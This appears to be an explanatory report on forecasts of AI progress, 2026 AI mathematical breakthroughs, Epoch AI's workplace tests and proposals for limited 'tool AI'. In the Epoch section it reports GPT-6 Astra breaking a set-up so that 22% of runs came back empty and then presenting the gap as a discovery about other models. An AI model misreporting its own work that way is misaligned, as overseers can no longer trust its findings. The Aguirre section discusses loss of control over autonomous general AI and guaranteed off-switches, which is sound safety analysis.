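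In an earlier question, from 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would eventually choose each description. Murphy and colleagues reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the chance of that scenario. These quantities differ, because an expert who is certain of moderate progress would still answer 23% if they expected 23% of the panel to choose rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* also objected to offering only three scenarios. The institute revised its report after the criticism, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

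The scenarios also combine abilities that may not arrive together. In the rapid scenario, AI cures cancers, writes prize-winning novels, fixes plumbing and does the dishes. In the slow scenario, AI rarely solves difficult problems in new ways, and household robots still need occasional help. By late 2026 AI was solving famous open problems in mathematics, so a panelist who expected household robots to stay clumsy until 2030 had no scenario that fitted well.

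### One mathematical feat or general AI

A forecast for a single expert achievement avoids some of these difficulties, because people can at least agree on what the achievement is. The panel's second wave, in August and September 2025, asked about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, offered by the Clay Mathematics Institute in 2000. Only one had a recognised solution. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts' median forecast was a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve another by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

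By the same calculation as before, the eighth-wave experts put the chance of AGI by 2039 at 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%. Together, the two sets of answers imply at least a 40% chance that around 2040 AI will have helped to solve a Millennium problem without being AGI. The experts avoided what Ban calls the AGI fallacy, the assumption that a task far beyond current systems requires general AI.

The 2023 AI Impacts respondents come out of this less well. They expected AI to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium problem in 27 years, or about 2050, three years *after* machines were better at every task. The date for every task has to be the latest of all the individual dates:

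T(every task) = max(T(task 1), T(task 2), T(task 3), …)

One defence is that machines could surpass human mathematicians and still fail at a problem that has defeated everyone. The two questions also went to different people, and three years is a small difference in such uncertain forecasts. But the respondents clearly didn't expect this feat to come decades before general AI.

### The 10% forecast and the Riemann hypothesis

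In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's AI, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems. The experts had given such an event a 10% chance by the end of 2027, and it seemed to have happened 13 months before that date.

But the question's rules make a "no" for 2027 almost certain. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognises the solution. The solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. Even if the two years had started on the day of the announcement, they would end in November 2028.

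The Clay Mathematics Institute does not seem to be in a hurry. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026), it calls the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" but says the path to rigorous human understanding will be arduous.

Questions about the same kind of feat will therefore have different answers. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires the AI to operate independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal.

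| Question | Forecast | After the November 2026 proof |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a problem by the end of 2027 | 10% | Almost certainly "no", because of the two-year wait |
| The same, by the end of 2030 | 20% | "Yes", if the Clay Institute recognises the proof in time |
| AI solves a problem independently | Median of December 2035, from 17 people | Disputable, because a mathematician guided the AI |

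The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The 10% forecast for 2027 will score (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01 under the official rules, but it would score (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 under the ordinary meaning of "solve".

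Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the institute's interview, gave only 2% for 2027 because of the Clay Institute's rules, so that figure is almost no guide to how good he expected AI to be. For 2030 he gave 40%, about twice the panel's median. Some of the experts also took the rule into account, while others ignored it, so the panel's 10% combines answers to two different questions.

Even if everyone had meant the ordinary sense of "solve", a single surprise would be weak evidence of poor judgement, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. The surprise would favour a rival who had said 50% by a factor of 0.50 / 0.10 = 5. That is worth taking into account, but the rival could have made one lucky guess. Hundreds of experts on the panel would not provide hundreds of separate tests, since they all forecast the same event with much the same information.

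The proof is much stronger evidence against some of the reasons experts gave. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, many of those with low forecasts doubted that the current kind of AI could make the deep conceptual advances these problems need, and several wanted entirely new architectures. One cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from having anything serious to say about them. Experts who gave 5% because they thought language models can't do original mathematics were wrong, but the proof doesn't contradict those who gave 5% because of the two-year wait.

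The proof has less bearing on the panel's date for AGI. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof, but the panel's definition of AGI also covers the work of managers, lawyers and everyone else who works mainly at a desk. The experts had already allowed for AI that could solve a Millennium problem without being AGI. The proof should move their AGI dates earlier only to the extent that they expect the same methods to work where answers are harder to check.

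Several misses in the same direction would be better evidence about the forecasters than one famous proof, and there are some. 80,000 Hours notes that in 2022 AI researchers did not expect AI to write simple Python code until about 2027, but it could by 2024 at the latest. In the panel's eighth wave, the median expert expected the best AI at the end of 2026 to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. On 8 May, before that wave closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model.

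## The AI mathematicians and scientists of 2026

The imaginary chemistry system from the introduction now has real counterparts, mostly in mathematics. In 2026 AI systems settled questions that no human expert had been able to settle, so they test the categories better than an invented example. The word "expert" also fits them less well than it fits the chemistry system, because the most successful ones are general models.

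Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, dates the run of results from May 2026, when OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about which polynomial formulas can be reversed. In September OpenAI solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium problems. The Riemann hypothesis was therefore the second Millennium problem AI had solved within three months.

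### The Riemann hypothesis

The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which turns one complex number into another. It states that, apart from a well-understood set of exceptions, the function equals zero only on one line. The positions of these zeros determine how closely a simple formula can estimate the number of primes below a given size. Mathematicians had explored what would follow if the hypothesis were true in hundreds of papers.

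Alpöge chose the problem and supplied the starting idea. He was combining two techniques in a simplified setting, and he directed Claude to the matching situation in the real problem. Claude then took over more and more of the work, and proposed how many times to repeat a central construction, which Alpöge thought would astonish other mathematicians. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." His timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November and begins with a construction that OpenAI had announced, so a rival company's work also contributed.

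It is hard to tell how much Alpöge's guidance mattered. In August Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude had failed to settle the hypothesis, although the attempt led to a new result about the zeta function. Three months later Claude succeeded with Alpöge guiding it. This is only weak evidence that the guidance mattered, because the October construction was new and the model may have improved. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, was meanwhile working without AI on a different proof, a 940-page manuscript that he considered far from ready. People might eventually have settled the hypothesis without AI, although nobody had done so in 167 years.

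Alpöge published the proof only as 17 million lines of computer code because he did not yet understand the argument well enough to write it up. The code is written for Lean, the proof checker that doubleAI also uses. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) says Lean is attractive because tiny errors often invalidate proofs that mathematicians thought were finished, and Lean reduces the need for repeated checking by hand.

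A program that accepts a proof may still have accepted a proof of the wrong thing. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) therefore goes through four questions:

1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis? Experts had already vetted it as part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people ran it without errors.
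3. Does it prove that exact statement and not a similar one? Two independent tools compared them and found a match.
4. Is every step valid? Several checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

All this took about a day. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one of the checkers checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo confirmed that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Both mathematicians used Claude to run their tests, but the verdicts came from the checkers, so Claude was not judging its own proof.

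### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions, each with three variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find out whether some choice of true or false for every variable satisfies the whole list. Trying every combination of *n* variables takes 2^n attempts, or about 10^30 for 100 variables. Better methods need fewer attempts, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was the conjecture that the time needed in the worst case always grows exponentially (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*).

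On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), and Anthropic posted its own refutation the next day. Both found algorithms that take 2^o(n) time, meaning the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*. For example, if the exponent were the square root of *n*, going from 100 variables to 10,000 would raise it from 10 to 100, whereas an exponent of *n*/10 would rise from 10 to 1,000.

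People did less of the work on the 3-SAT algorithm than on the Riemann proof. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal research version of Claude discovered the algorithm, finding the central idea on 16 October without human input. The paper is labelled as written mostly by AI, with "some parts" understood by humans. Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) notes that OpenAI likewise published its manuscript and Lean files.

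Both companies checked their results in Lean, but a person still had to compare the formal statement with the theorem in the paper. Stefan Szeider did this for OpenAI's version and reported in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, but with a weaker bound than the main theorem in OpenAI's paper. The weaker bound is still enough to refute ETH.

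Szeider also calculated how large an input must be before OpenAI's algorithm does better than trying every combination. For the better of its two versions, the input must have at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number about 39,000 digits long, and no computer could store it. The result matters a great deal to theorists because it removes the basis for every proof that assumed ETH, but it is of no direct use to an engineer with a scheduling problem. Lance Fortnow (2026) reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers had posted simpler proofs within days.

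### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, three weeks before the ETH announcement, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, a release mathematicians now call "The Drop". According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The manuscripts solved or made progress on 372 of these problems, or about 9%. Williams counts 706 significant results in the release.

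Humans contributed mostly by choosing the problems, and the checking was uneven. About 45% of the papers came with code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which left roughly 400 for people to read. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the three were withdrawn because of a sign error. Three withdrawals out of 722 are weak evidence of a low error rate, because nobody could have read 400 research papers properly in a day.

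OpenAI's model made progress on 372 research problems, 9% of those it was given. That percentage would be a failing exam score, but a mathematician who made progress on that many problems would be one of the most productive in history. The number of successes matters more than the percentage where one success is enough.

### Specialists and general models

The makers of specialist systems for mathematics have used grand names for them. The official history of Lean describes Aristotle, which the company Harmonic released in October 2025, as "a mathematical superintelligence". It says Axiom, another company, started that month to build a "quantitative super-intelligence". A year later, general models were solving the most famous problems in mathematics.

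Claude Fable 5, which found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, also writes software and drafts letters. The systems behind the ETH refutations and the 722 manuscripts are harder to classify because the companies have not released them. Anthropic calls its system a version of Claude, which is a general family of models. But either company could have given its research model much more training in mathematics, and outsiders cannot test whether such a model still does other tasks well.

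Breadth probably helped with the Riemann proof. The argument draws on many parts of number theory, including some in which Alpöge had little expertise, and writing 17 million lines of Lean is a large programming project as well as a mathematical one. A program limited to one branch of number theory might not have come up with the ideas or been able to write them in Lean. It is still unclear whether general models are better for mathematics than specialized ones, because Anthropic and OpenAI can spend far more than Harmonic or Axiom, and no one has compared the two kinds of system with equal budgets.

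General models are also stronger in some subjects than in others. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 170 for mathematics, a record at the time, and 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. These differences are small, and both models are very strong in both subjects.

### Google's AI co-scientist

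Unlike the AI mathematicians, an AI scientist for laboratory work can't check its own best ideas. Google introduced the best-known example, the AI co-scientist, in February 2025. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis et al., 2025) describes it as a group of agents built on Gemini 2.0, one of Google's general models. A researcher types in a goal in ordinary language. One agent proposes hypotheses from the scientific literature, another reviews them as a critical referee would, and a third runs a tournament in which they compete in pairs. Other agents combine and improve the winners, and the cycle repeats.

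The tournament uses Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. A hypothesis rated 200 points above another should win about 76% of their contests. The language model picks the winner of each contest, whereas in chess the rules determine who wins. A high rating therefore means that the model repeatedly picked the hypothesis, which may or may not be true. Gottweis and colleagues found that higher-rated answers were more often right on a set of difficult science questions, but those questions had known answers.

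Human scientists then tested some of the proposals in the laboratory:

- **Leukaemia.** The co-scientist suggested existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia. Specialists chose which ones to test, and several slowed the growth of leukaemia cells in a dish.
- **Liver scarring.** The co-scientist proposed three kinds of drug target to Gary Peltz's group at Stanford. Drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in small lumps of lab-grown human liver tissue.
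- **Bacterial evolution.** José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent about a decade finding out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. The co-scientist took two days to put their unpublished answer, that the DNA borrows tails from different viruses, at the top of its list.

The bacterial result is the hardest to interpret, though it sounds the most impressive. New Scientist's *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?* (2025) reported that the system had access to an earlier paper by the same team that contained an important part of the answer. The team had also asked a precise question, which is easier to do when one knows the answer. The ten years included all the experiments that showed the hypothesis was right, none of which the co-scientist did, so comparing its two days with the team's ten years is not a fair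 measure of speed.

Like doubleAI's WarpSpeed, the co-scientist is a general model inside a specialised system, but it relies on people and laboratory experiments rather than automatic verifiers to check its output. Rebuilding it around a stronger model would probably give better hypotheses, but the speed at which cells grow would still limit how quickly they could be tested.

### Why mathematics came first

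Suppose a system has a 1% chance of solving a problem each time it tries. After 300 independent attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

A proof checker can pick out the successful attempts within minutes or hours. Without a checker, the user has 300 answers, about three of them right, and can't tell which. If testing each answer takes a week in the laboratory, testing all 300 one after another takes almost six years.

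A checker also helps with training. Developers can give a model millions of problems, reward it whenever the checker accepts its answer, and repeat the process without paying anyone to read the answers. Counterexamples are often even easier to check. A computer can confirm a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture just by doing some algebra and showing that two different inputs give the same output.

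Other fields differ in how quickly, cheaply and reliably someone can tell a good answer from a bad one.

| Work | How to tell whether it is good | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| A proof in Lean | Run a proof checker | Minutes to hours |
| Faster software | Run tests and time it | Seconds to hours |
| A drug's effect on cells | Do an experiment | Days to weeks |
| A drug's effect on patients | Run clinical trials | Years |
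| Which research question to pursue | See what comes of it, or ask people with good judgement | Years, and the judges may disagree |

On this view, progress should come in roughly the order of the table. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, drew an alarming conclusion from this. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, he expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which he points out includes improving AI itself. Williams considers the opposite possibility, that this kind of intelligence does not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding, so AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle with a task like planning a wedding.

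The two views are partly compatible, because it is hard to test a wedding plan definitively before the wedding. They differ on whether skills that a model learns on checkable problems carry over to problems that are hard to check. Ease of checking also can't fully explain AI's success in mathematics. The subject needs no equipment, its literature is largely available as text, and companies chose famous problems partly because solving them brings publicity.

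### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, has tested models on work that is hard to check automatically. It gave them tasks from its staff's jobs and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October round of tests with six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

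*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November round, which also covered six models. None met the employee standard on any task. The table gives the average scores of the two leading companies' best models in each round.

| | October 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 65% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 82% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| OpenAI | 65% (GPT-6 Astra) | 65% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

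The two November models score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so the 17-point gap between them suggests that benchmarks miss much of what an employer wants. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as Epoch would expect a contractor to.

A model's average score can improve a lot without the model passing any more tasks. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one independently. At 65% per requirement, it would pass the task about once in 5,500 attempts, and at 82%, about once in 53. To pass half the time, it would need almost 97%. Real requirements are not independent, but the calculation shows how October's and November's averages could rise a lot while the number of passes stayed at zero.

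The zero also depends on which tasks Epoch kept. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that they removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops every task that AI masters, the best model will always score zero, however much it improves. The result is good evidence that AI cannot yet replace Epoch's staff, but not that AI can do none of their work.

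In the research tasks of the November round, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. In a pilot experiment in the October round, GPT-6 Astra capped the length of other models' output so tightly that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a discovery about those models' abilities. Asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 made a chart with so much information that it was hard to read, while Epoch's own designer made a simple one.

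These are mostly failures of judgement. A careful researcher who saw 22% of the runs come back empty would suspect the set-up first. The models also chose their own output over better human work, which is a serious handicap when there is no outside check. This is also a reason for caution about the co-scientist's tournament, where a language model picks the winners, although Epoch tested different models on different work.

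### What to call such a system

The systems that proved theorems were mostly different versions from those Epoch tested, so the contrast may be between a company's best research model and its ordinary product. This is less of a concern with Fable 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the model solved two open problems in theoretical physics in the same month that it failed every one of Epoch's tasks. Ethan Mollick, whom Mowshowitz cites, calls it "jagged AGI".

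None of the older labels fits as well. Bostrom's "domain-specific" superintelligence covers the mathematics, but such a system should be unusable elsewhere, and Fable 5.2 is useful for a huge range of work. ASI doesn't fit because it requires superiority at virtually everything. Ban's original definition of AXI excludes Fable 5.2 for the same reason it excludes chatbots. AEI fits the precision with which Lean checks each step, but that precision is missing when the same kind of model designs an experiment.

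A model that fails Epoch's tasks could still be plain AGI, depending on whom it is compared with. Epoch hires people with unusual skills, and most adults would fail the tasks too. A model could therefore be better than every mathematician at proving certain theorems, worse than Epoch's staff at writing research reports, and better than the median adult at both. Genewein and colleagues' definition of AGI uses only the comparison with the median adult.

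### Solving and understanding

In September 2026, before the Riemann and ETH results, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, objected to how AI companies were using the subject. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and the other medallists accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but argued that solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that treating famous problems as benchmarks harms mathematics.

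The proxy used to work well because a person could hardly prove a great theorem without understanding a lot of mathematics along the way. Tao said in March that mathematicians value the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need a new kind of mathematics or a new link between distant areas. Alpöge's proof may contain one of these, but at first hardly anyone could tell. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide to the proof with help from three companies' AI systems. The guide reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims and proves none of them outright, although the Lean code proves them all. Anyone can confirm that the hypothesis is true, but the reason is still obscure even to specialists.

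Poor explanation is a recurring weakness. In August Alpöge announced an answer to an old question about the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere, with a paper of nearly 100 pages he had written using Claude. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid, quoted in Quanta Magazine, called the paper "so poorly written".

AI may also help to close the gap. Five days after Alpöge's announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. A shorter proof is not always clearer, but there is far less of it to read, and the group also released a longer edition meant to be easier to read. Anthropic has also used AI to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which human mathematicians completed in the 1990s, into a form that a computer can check. This added confidence in known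 mathematics, and Anthropic did not claim a new result.

An unexplained answer can still be useful. A correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis would establish every theorem that assumes it, even if nobody could follow the proof. Similarly, a drug company may value a molecule that works for unknown reasons.

The medallists' objection still matters for the word "expert", which covers two abilities that usually go together in people. One is getting results, which Morris and colleagues' levels measure. The other is understanding how the parts of a subject fit together and being able to explain it. Ban chose the word for this second ability. The AI mathematicians of 2026 are clearly experts in the first sense. The evidence for the second is mixed. Claude made suggestions that looked like deep insight to Alpöge, but it has also produced papers that specialists struggle to read.

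Universities test the second ability with oral exams, in which examiners ask why a step works or what would go wrong without one of the assumptions. Number theorists could examine Claude on the Riemann proof in the same way, once they understand the proof well enough to judge the answers.

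## Proposals to build expert systems and stop short of general ones

Several writers want developers to build AI systems that match or beat experts at particular kinds of work, but choose not to build one system that does everything. Some fear losing control of a general system, while others think specialized systems work better.

### Aguirre's classes of AI

The most detailed limits are those of Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*. Anthony Aguirre is a physics professor affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. His main classes are:

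| Class | What it can do | Aguirre's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI | One task or family of tasks | AlphaFold, chess programs |
| Human-competitive general-purpose AI | Many kinds of task at an average human level, sometimes better | OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.5 |
| Expert-competitive general-purpose AI | Most tasks at expert level, with limited autonomy | Possibly OpenAI's o3 with added tools, in mathematics, programming and some sciences |
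| Full AGI | Roughly all intellectual tasks at expert level or above, without help | None |
| Superintelligence | Far more than all human experts together | None |

"Expert-competitive" AI reaches expert level at most tasks, so despite its name it is much broader than AXI or AEI. Aguirre also sets a higher standard for full AGI than most definitions do, close to the AI Futures Project's TED-AI. Aguirre concedes that only a large group of top experts, not any single person, has such abilities.

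Aguirre thinks the greatest danger comes from combining three properties: autonomy (acting independently), generality (doing many kinds of task and learning new ones) and intelligence (doing them well). A system that lacks one of these still needs people to act on its advice, handle everything outside its field or correct its mistakes. A system with all three could replace people altogether. He doubts that anyone could control a system they can neither understand nor predict. If they could, he expects that power would become concentrated in a few companies or governments.

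### Which combinations the rules would allow

Aguirre's rules get stricter as a system combines more of the three properties. A system counts as strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks. A "safety case" is a developer's argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptably low. Some of the examples below are Aguirre's.

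| Strong in | Example | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | Spelling checker | None |
| Autonomy only | Program that bids in auctions | Free to train; release may need a safety case |
| Generality only | GPT-4 | The same |
| Intelligence only | AlphaFold | The same |
| Autonomy and generality | Capable but limited personal assistant | Developer registers the training; release needs a safety case and independent audits |
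| Autonomy and intelligence | Chemistry system that runs a laboratory overnight | The same |
| Generality and intelligence | Expert-level system that only answers questions | The same |
| All three | Full AGI | Regulator approves the plan before training; release needs a guarantee of bounded risk and an off-switch that nobody can remove |

The only outright ban would be a separate rule against any model that used more than 10^27 operations in training, about 50 times Aguirre's figure for GPT-4, or that ran at more than 10^20 operations a second. Full AGI below those limits would be legal if its developer could guarantee that it was safe, which Aguirre does not think anyone can do yet.

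New regulators take years to set up, so Aguirre wants legislators to start with liability. The developer of a system with all three properties would have to pay for any harm it caused, even if nobody could prove negligence. Developers of weak, narrow or passive systems could apply to be covered by the ordinary rules, under which a victim has to show fault. A company could then reduce its legal risk by giving up whichever of the three properties mattered least to its product.

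The three properties do not capture every danger. A chemistry system that only answers questions is strong in intelligence alone, so its developer could train it without telling anyone, even if the system could design nerve agents. Aguirre acknowledges this problem for an expert system in virology, which he would probably move to a stricter tier.

The categories are also hard to apply. Aguirre counts MuZero as strongly general, although it needed separate training for each game. The coding agents of late 2026 are clearly general and work for long periods without help, but a regulator would have to decide whether they are at expert level "across a broad range of tasks". Epoch AI's tests on its own staff's work suggest that they are not, but the agents' results in mathematics and software suggest that they are at least close. Regulators would therefore face the same disagreement that already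 exists over what counts as AGI.

A limit on computing power avoids that problem, but it weakens with time. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of general models, 10^27 operations would achieve after five years what once took about 10^29, since 2.5^5 is roughly 98. He expects governments would have to lower the limit or replace it with rules based on what systems can do.

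### Tool AI

Instead, Aguirre wants developers to build "tool AI", which combines narrow systems, general models of about human ability and guaranteed human control. One of his designs divides a fixed computing budget in half. The first half trains a general model to a near-human level, and the second makes it superhuman in a narrow range of tasks, much as a human expert specializes after a general education.

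Guaranteed control means that people make the important decisions and that developers can state and justify the probability that the system will exceed its limits. Aircraft makers already do this for mechanical failures. Aguirre hopes developers will eventually prove some properties mathematically, such as that a person can always switch the system off. In 2025 this was possible only for short programs and simple properties. AI has since become far better at writing proofs, but someone still has to define "under human control" precisely enough to prove it.

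Aguirre thinks humanity would lose surprisingly little by stopping there. He argues that physics does not need an artificial nuclear physicist because it already has human ones who could use better tools. He admits that cures for diseases would take longer to find, which he considers a real drawback. He still favors waiting because people can build AGI later but can't undo a disaster caused by rushing. This argument is strong for humanity as a whole, but not for people who will die of a disease during the wait.

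### Drexler's AI services

Aguirre's idea of combining limited systems has a precursor in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019). Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected that most studies of superintelligence imagined a single mind pursuing its own goals. He started from what AI developers produce, systems that perform tasks for people, and called the likely result "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS).

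Lee (2021), in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*, describes a service as something that delivers a bounded result for a specific task, using bounded resources and time. Suppose a laboratory wants a new antibiotic. One service searches the literature, another designs molecules, a third predicts side effects and a fourth plans the trial. Each could be far better than any human at its job, and each stops once it delivers its result. If no service exists for some step, a service specialising in AI development builds one.

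That last step makes the collection general. Drexler writes in his workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), that automated service development "is general intelligence", and that the C in CAIS plays the same role as the G in AGI. Automating service development could also cause an intelligence explosion. In a summary of the report, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Shah (2019) writes that services that automate AI research could take AI past human abilities before anyone builds a single general agent.

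Drexler therefore does not propose stopping short of superintelligence. On DeepMind's grid, each service would count as narrow, but the whole collection would count as general. He called his account mostly a description of where AI was heading and only partly a recommendation, whereas Aguirre wants governments to change that direction.

### Humanist superintelligence

Microsoft adopted similar language in November 2025, when it set up a team to build "humanist superintelligence". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, defines this in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) as very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. He wants systems that are "problem-oriented and tend towards the domain specific", with real restrictions on autonomy. He argues that a series of specialised superintelligences would be easier to control than an unlimited one that keeps improving itself.

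His three examples are a medical superintelligence, AI for clean energy and a personal companion for everyone. The companion does not fit the definition well, because a system that would help its user learn, work, get things done and feel supported is hardly specific to one domain.

Microsoft also had commercial reasons for the project. According to Fortune (2025), its earlier agreement with OpenAI had barred it from doing its own AGI research and limited the size of the models it could train. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) presented the new team as an attempt to catch up in the race to build AGI, although Suleyman says he rejects the idea of a race.

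### MAI-DxO's 304 cases

Suleyman's main evidence is MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that Microsoft announced in June 2025 in King and Nori's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

Each test begins with a few sentences about a patient, such as a 29-year-old woman with a sore throat and bleeding near her tonsils. The system can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case file acts as gatekeeper and reveals only what the system asks for. If the system orders a test the real doctors never ran, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the system was on the wrong track. A second language model grades the diagnosis and counts it as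 correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the true one.

MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the most likely diseases, the second chooses tests, the third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to wasteful spending, and the fifth checks for mistakes.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of visits and tests |
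|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 without the panel | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3 and a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3 and no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels together | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The physicians could not use search engines, language models or any other online source, because the published cases, with their answers, are on the internet. All 21 were generalists, 17 in primary care and four in hospitals, who in practice might refer such patients to specialists. They spent an average of 12 minutes on each case. They saw only the 56 most recent cases, on which the AI systems tended to do slightly better than on the full set.

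Physicians averaged 20% on these cases, and the best one scored 41%, half of MAI-DxO's score. Suleyman later described the average as a maximum, writing that doctors "max out at about 20%."

A later version of the study, published in *Science* in October 2026, removed some of the restrictions. According to the Korean news report 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the cases correctly. General physicians diagnosed 22% correctly without reference material and 36% with textbooks and web searches. If the two sets of results are comparable, the ban on references accounted for 14 points of the 61-point gap, or a little under a quarter. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) used the fairer comparison, with physicians who had references, and reported that the system was more than twice as accurate.

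On a separate set of cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. Its lead was 33 points, down from 47 over physicians with references, which suggests that cases chosen for their difficulty exaggerate its advantage. The original 304 cases also included no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system diagnoses a disease that isn't there.

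Suleyman called the *Science* results an important step towards medical superintelligence. They are impressive, but domain-specific superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would have to be far better than the best specialists, and the study did not test any of them. Nori and colleagues ask whether the right comparison is an individual doctor or a whole hospital team. Diagnosis is only one part of medicine. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that a simulation does not show whether patients would do better. A study with real patients at a Boston hospital should help answer that question.

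### The case for specialisation

Suleyman and Aguirre favour limited systems mainly for safety, whereas Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, favour specialisation because they expect it to work better. Their alternative to AGI is "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which they define as intelligence that can adapt "to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new tasks, because no list of tests could cover every skill.

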